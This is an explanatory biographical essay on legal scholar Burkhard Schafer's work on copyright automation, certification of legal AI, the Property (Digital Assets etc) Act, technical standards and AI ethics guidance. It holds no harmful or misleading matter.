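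The test of a substantial part is also difficult because British courts consider the importance of the copied part as well as its size, so a small detail can be substantial. A fixed limit of, say, 10% of the picture would give wrong results in the same way as the 14-day rule for faulty goods. It would rule out a collage that uses a large stretch of featureless sky but allow one that copies only the face that made the picture famous.

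Parody is harder still. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. In 2015 no program could reliably recognise a joke. Current models often can, which makes this part of the test less of an obstacle. But the court also asked judges to strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and the parodist's freedom of expression, and better models do not remove this difficulty, because two competent judges may disagree about where the balance lies.

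Generative AI has since made machine-assisted creative work common, and DECaDE's engineers have made most progress on the question of permission. An owner can attach a statement of rights to an image file, but most social media platforms strip it out. DECaDE therefore combined the statement with an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint calculated from the image. If the statement is lost, either the watermark or the fingerprint can be used to find a stored copy. In 2023 the centre also built DECORAIT, a registry on a distributed ledger where creators can record whether AI developers may train on their work.

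DECaDE and its partners later ran workshops and found that creators wanted more than a single yes-or-no choice. The creators wanted a refusal to stay with the work wherever it went, and they wanted to attach conditions, including payment, to a permission. Software can represent such wishes quite well because the owner chooses them and can state them in advance.

However, copyright law doesn't depend only on the owner's wishes. A parodist doesn't need the owner's permission, and owners are most likely to refuse it when they are the target of the parody. A program that obeyed every recorded refusal would therefore block lawful parodies. The illustrator, like the factory owner whose complaint button disappeared, would lose the chance to act first and argue afterwards. She would keep that chance if the program only warned her, but then it could no longer guarantee that the finished work complies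 with copyright law.

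## Public advice and current affiliations

Schafer has also advised institutions that write rules for technology, including a professional body, Parliament and a European group that drafts guidance on AI. Much of this advice concerns the difficulty of saying with confidence whether a product meets a legal requirement written in general terms.

### Certifying legal software

On 1 August 2018, Edinburgh Law School reported that Schafer had given evidence to a commission on algorithms in the justice system. The Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors, was running the commission, and its president, Christina Blacklaws, chaired it. Schafer drew on a recent report for the German Ministry of Justice about algorithms and consumer protection. He raised the possibility of certifying legal AI programs as the profession certifies lawyers, and discussed what this would mean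 for the Law Society and for the companies that insure lawyers against negligence claims.

The comparison with people has limits, though the reasons given here are not taken from his evidence. Exams cover a small sample of the law, but examiners can assume that someone who reasons well about one lease will reason tolerably about the next. That assumption is less safe with software, which may answer a hard question well and an easy one badly. A solicitor who misreads a time limit also harms only a few clients, whereas a program repeats the misreading in every firm that uses it, and an insurer may face hundreds of claims at once. Insurers would therefore have a strong reason to demand a certificate, but the certifier would have a harder job than an examiner.

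Another witness, Roger Bickerstaff of the law firm Bird & Bird, gave nearly the opposite advice. According to UKAuthority's *Commission hears call for public register of justice AI systems*, he opposed requiring approval before deployment. He thought approval would be slow and expensive, and that the approving body would probably know less than the developers. He proposed an independent public register so that outsiders could examine the systems in use.

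Veale (2019), in *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, set out the commission's conclusions after four public hearings and interviews with more than 75 experts. By then the commission had narrowed its subject to criminal justice. It found few explicit standards and little openness about which systems the police, courts and prisons were using. Its 30 detailed recommendations included:

- a national register of algorithmic systems in criminal justice, with information about their audits and training data;
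- a binding code for buying such systems, and a rule that public bodies never leave value-laden design choices to contractors;
- a published assessment of the effects on equality before any public body deploys a consequential system;
- explanations of individual decisions, to help people judge whether to go to court, and of each system as a whole, for outside scrutiny;
- a clear legal basis for every system, declared in advance.

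The register closely resembles Bickerstaff's proposal. Schafer is listed as a contributor, but the recommendations don't include certification modelled on the legal profession's. Certification appears only as one of several tools, alongside contract terms, that public buyers could use to make suppliers consider human rights. This may be partly because the commission had a narrower subject, systems that the state uses on suspects and prisoners, whereas a certificate like a solicitor's suits a program that advises clients.

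Veale's figures for facial recognition point to a more basic problem. South Wales Police used one supplier's software to look for wanted people at public events. Of the 2,632 matches it reported at a Champions League football game, 3% were correct. The police then set the software to require a closer resemblance. After that, 61% of 18 matches were correct at a small music festival, but only 9% of 60 at a boxing event. Such rates depend on the crowd, the number of wanted people in it and the quality of the photographs, so the police couldn't have predicted them from a certificate for the software alone.

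Veale also describes a field that already had certification. A national body accredited forensic laboratories under two international standards, but some practitioners thought other standards suited digital evidence better. The forensic science regulator had no statutory power to withdraw a laboratory's accreditation, though Parliament gave it enforcement powers in 2021. Schafer's proposal would face both difficulties, because it would need a standard that fits legal software and someone with the power to withdraw certificates.

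### The third category of property

On 5 December 2024, Schafer gave oral evidence to a House of Lords committee on the Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill. He appeared for DECaDE and had coordinated its responses to earlier consultations.

English law traditionally divides personal property, which is roughly everything except land, into two categories. *Things in possession* are physical objects, such as a bicycle. *Things in action* are rights that the holder can enforce only through the courts, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, because it isn't a physical object and nobody owes its holder anything. The *third category* covers things that people can own but that fit neither description.

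The question matters most when something goes wrong, such as when a company holding customers' bitcoin goes bankrupt. A customer who still owns the bitcoin can ask for it back, but one who only has a claim for money must join the other creditors and may recover very little.

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed in 2023 that legislation should confirm the third category of property. The Bill did this without defining the category. Its main clause provides only that something can be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories.

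English judges had been treating cryptocurrency as property since 2019, so the Bill could seem unnecessary. Matt Green, a lawyer who had worked on one of the first cases, gave evidence alongside Schafer and told the House of Lords committee that the Bill was not strictly necessary under the common law (the law that judges develop case by case). He still supported it, with a change of wording, because he understood that some judges were nervous about going beyond the two old categories of property.

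Schafer agreed that the law was fairly clear, but said lawyers lacked the confidence to say so. Those he had spoken to thought they knew the answer but worried about putting their names to it, especially in small firms that handled the estates of people who had died. He hoped a statute would make their advice cheaper and more definite.

This is a good answer to Green's objection, since a rule that only specialists trust is of little use to a family whose solicitor handles bitcoin once in ten years. But the evidence for it is thin. Schafer told the committee he was reporting conversations with research partners, not a scientific study. Asked about businesses, he said they were happy about the Bill but had not been very worried before it.

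He also pointed out that the common law can develop only if people bring cases, and that some useful cases may never reach a court. He imagined a competitor to Amazon that finds a way to sell customers an e-book outright instead of licensing it to them. The seller and the customers are happy, so nobody sues. But the seller still can't be sure that the customers own anything, and may decide not to invest in the idea. Schafer said that a Scottish court could declare the legal position without a dispute. He doubted that an English court could, then offered to withdraw the comment because he was no expert in English law. English courts can in fact make declarations, but his concern still applies because they are generally reluctant to answer questions that nobody is disputing.

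The Bill did little to remove this uncertainty, because the seller would still need a court to decide whether this kind of e-book qualified. Schafer therefore suggested adding a list of factors that "the courts may consider". These could include how much control the asset gives its holder, whether it is rivalrous (meaning that one person's use of it excludes everyone else's), and expert guidance and industry standards. Developers would then know what to build and prove. An ordinary e-book file would be unlikely to count as rivalrous, since anyone can copy it, but a token that lets only one reader at a time open the book might.

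He did not want to go as far as the United States, where the new Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code regulates digital assets in much more detail. He told the committee that the technical competence of the Law Commission's consultation had impressed people in industry, and that the Bill had lost much of that competence. For the same reason, he wanted the list to focus on how an asset behaves and how its makers have programmed it, rather than on economic or ethical arguments about whether it is good.

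Schafer also told the peers that he regretted how eagerly the creative and heritage sectors had adopted NFTs to certify ownership and authenticity, because neither the technology nor the law was ready (Edinburgh Law School, *Burkhard Schafer gives evidence at House of Lords*, 2025). But he thought that these sectors badly needed a digital replacement for traditional property, and that the Bill would make room for a better one than NFTs.

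Other lawyers opposed the Bill. Lord Sandhurst, one of the peers, reported that the City of London Law Society's financial law committee expected uncertainty and expense, particularly for lenders who accept digital assets as security for a loan. Schafer said this was outside his competence, but his impression was that not much could go wrong, because the Bill would allow banks to take such security without forcing them to.

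In *Written Evidence*, Schäfer and Hoffmann (2024) wanted Parliament to restrict the Bill to cryptoassets or reject it. (The first author is Quentin Schäfer, not Burkhard Schafer.) They saw no obvious deficiency in the common law and thought opening the category to other digital things would make the law less certain. Burkhard Schafer's e-book example gives them some support. If the useful cases seldom reach court, the limits of an undefined category may stay unclear for years. Their argument is weaker for bitcoin, where judges had already resolved most of the legal doubt and a statute only had to remove the rest.

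The Bill received Royal Assent, the last step in becoming law, on 2 December 2025 and came into force the same day, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. The Act lists no factors for courts to consider. It leaves them to work out the limits of the third category and the rights that go with it, as the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains. The Commission's separate recommendations on using crypto-tokens as security, the subject that had worried the City lawyers, were still under consideration. A small firm can now advise on a client's bitcoin with more confidence, but the e-book seller's position still depends on a future court decision.

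### Technical standards and the Graz fellowship

In 2023, Schafer held an Austrian Standards Fellowship at the University of Graz, where he researched the industry standards that he later wanted courts to consider. A *technical standard* is a published specification for a product or process, and a law may refer to it or require it.

The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal at the time and adopted in 2024, shows why lawyers should care about technical standards. It requires, for example, that high-risk AI systems be accurate enough for their purpose, but it does not say how accurate. Standards bodies are supposed to supply such details. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The experts on a standards committee may therefore decide much of what the law demands in practice.

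Schafer told the University of Graz that standards were "a bit of a blind spot" in legal education and research. Law schools do not normally teach students to read or reason with them, and he saw almost no theoretical work on what kind of thing they are. The Court of Justice of the European Union has begun to answer that question. It decided in 2016 that a standard of this kind forms part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required the disclosure of several such standards, which had been available only for a fee.

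He gave the Law Commission's work on digital assets as an example of a private standard gaining legal weight. He thought the Commission had essentially taken ERC-721, a standard for NFTs on the Ethereum blockchain, and given it extra legal significance. ERC-721 specifies how an NFT must behave, and includes a function that reports the token's "owner", which in the software means whichever account holds the token.

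If a thief steals a collector's password and moves her token to another account, the function will report the thief's account as the owner, although English law would normally still treat the collector as the owner. (This example is not Schafer's.) A court that relied on the function's result to decide legal ownership would reward the theft. The standard can help to show that a token gives its holder control, but not who ought to have that control. This is a reason to say only that courts *may* consider standards, as Schafer later proposed to the Lords.

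The other subject of his fellowship was automated legal translation. He expected it to affect the justice system more deeply than many technologies that get more headlines, especially in countries like Scotland and Austria, which have more than one official language and diverse immigrant communities. At the time there were few standards for machine translation, and none from the European standards organisations. He wanted lawyers and humanities scholars to help write new standards.

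A hypothetical letter from a German landlord shows what they could contribute. The sentence *Sie müssen nicht ausziehen* means "you do not have to move out", but a word-for-word translation produces something close to "you must not move out". That turns a reassurance into a prohibition, yet a test that counts correct words would give it a good mark because only a word or two is wrong. Current models seldom make this mistake, but a standard would still have to specify how rare serious mistakes must be and which documents a human translator has to check. Those are partly legal questions, because the answers depend on what the reader stands to lose.

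### His view of the AI risk debate in 2023

In the same interview, Schafer complained that discussion of "trustworthy" AI had shrunk to narrow engineering questions, as if the only harms worth considering were those that slightly better computing could fix. He also criticised "equally misguided fearmongering about a future 'singularity'", the idea that AI will improve itself beyond human understanding or control. He wanted the humanities to provide rigorous, technically informed voices between these two positions. The interview is undated, but he mentions the British AI summit and a Law Commission paper published "this year", which point to 2023.

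His own work supports the first complaint quite well. Better engineering would not help a programmer determine what a "reasonable time" is, or help a standards committee decide how many mistranslated eviction letters are acceptable.

He gave no argument in the interview for the second. The closest he came was his general view that new technologies mostly create variants of old problems, for which the law already has remedies. This view seems weakest in the case he dismisses. Legal remedies usually require somebody whom a court can order to stop or pay, and enough time to act once the harm is known. People who worry about losing control of AI fear that neither condition will hold. AI systems have also become far more capable since 2023, so the remark is best read as his view at that time.

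### AI4People and its Playbook

Schafer has also helped write guidance on AI ethics. He chairs a working group of AI4People, a European initiative whose institute brings together policymakers, researchers, companies and civil society. The SCRIPT Centre and the University of Graz had earlier worked with AI4People on European standards for the ethical use of legal technology.

The group's *AI4People Playbook* came out in December 2025. According to Edinburgh Law School's *New playbook for a proportional approach to ethical AI requirements* (2026), it expands on ideas from six workshops and explains how organisations can apply ethical obligations in practice. Kennedy, Chazerand and colleagues, including Schafer (2025), offer 91 pages of recommendations, existing resources and real cases, and want organisations to go "beyond regulatory compliance".

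The subtitle refers to a "proportional approach". In European law, proportionality generally means that a burden should be no heavier than its purpose justifies. For AI, this suggests that an organisation should put more effort into checking a system when a mistake could do more harm.

A housing charity, for example, might use one language model for two jobs. (This example is not from the *Playbook*.) The first is tidying up the minutes of staff meetings, where a quick look over the result is enough. The second is drafting advice for tenants who face eviction. Before using the model for this, the charity should test it on past cases with known outcomes. An adviser should then check every draft, and tenants should have an easy way to question the advice. Applying the same checks to both jobs would either waste time on the minutes or put people's homes at risk.

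This approach attaches the duties to a particular use, so it handles results like those of the South Wales cameras better than a certificate for the software does. But the organisation usually has to judge for itself how high the stakes are, and it saves money if it judges them to be low.

Kennedy and colleagues reply in effect that ethics serves an organisation's own interest, calling an ethical perspective the most effective way to prevent costly mistakes. That is plausible where the organisation suffers the consequences, for instance when it has to withdraw a faulty product. But when a tenant loses her home after bad advice, she suffers most of the harm, and the charity may never hear of it. Guidance that appeals to an organisation's own interest is weakest in such cases, so liability and outside inspection still matter.

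### Current affiliations

UKRI's *Advisory Board*, last updated on 31 March 2026, lists Schafer as Professor of Computational Legal Theory at the University of Edinburgh and a member of the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) advisory board. The board advises the council on the needs of researchers in the arts and humanities and helps it develop partnerships.

The university announced the appointment on 30 April 2025. In Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer appointed to AHRC advisory board* (2025), he said that a key question for him was how to improve collaboration between the research councils, which each fund different disciplines. Citing his own projects, he argued that the humanities can add real value to research with a strong technological focus. He also described himself as a co-investigator on Creative Informatics.

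The law school's notice about the *Playbook*, which describes him as chair of the AI4People working group, dates from 20 February 2026.

His undated university profile is the only source for some other roles, including membership of a data ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute, a panel on policing technology and an accreditation panel of the Law Society of Scotland. The profile is out of date, so it is weak evidence that he still holds any of them.
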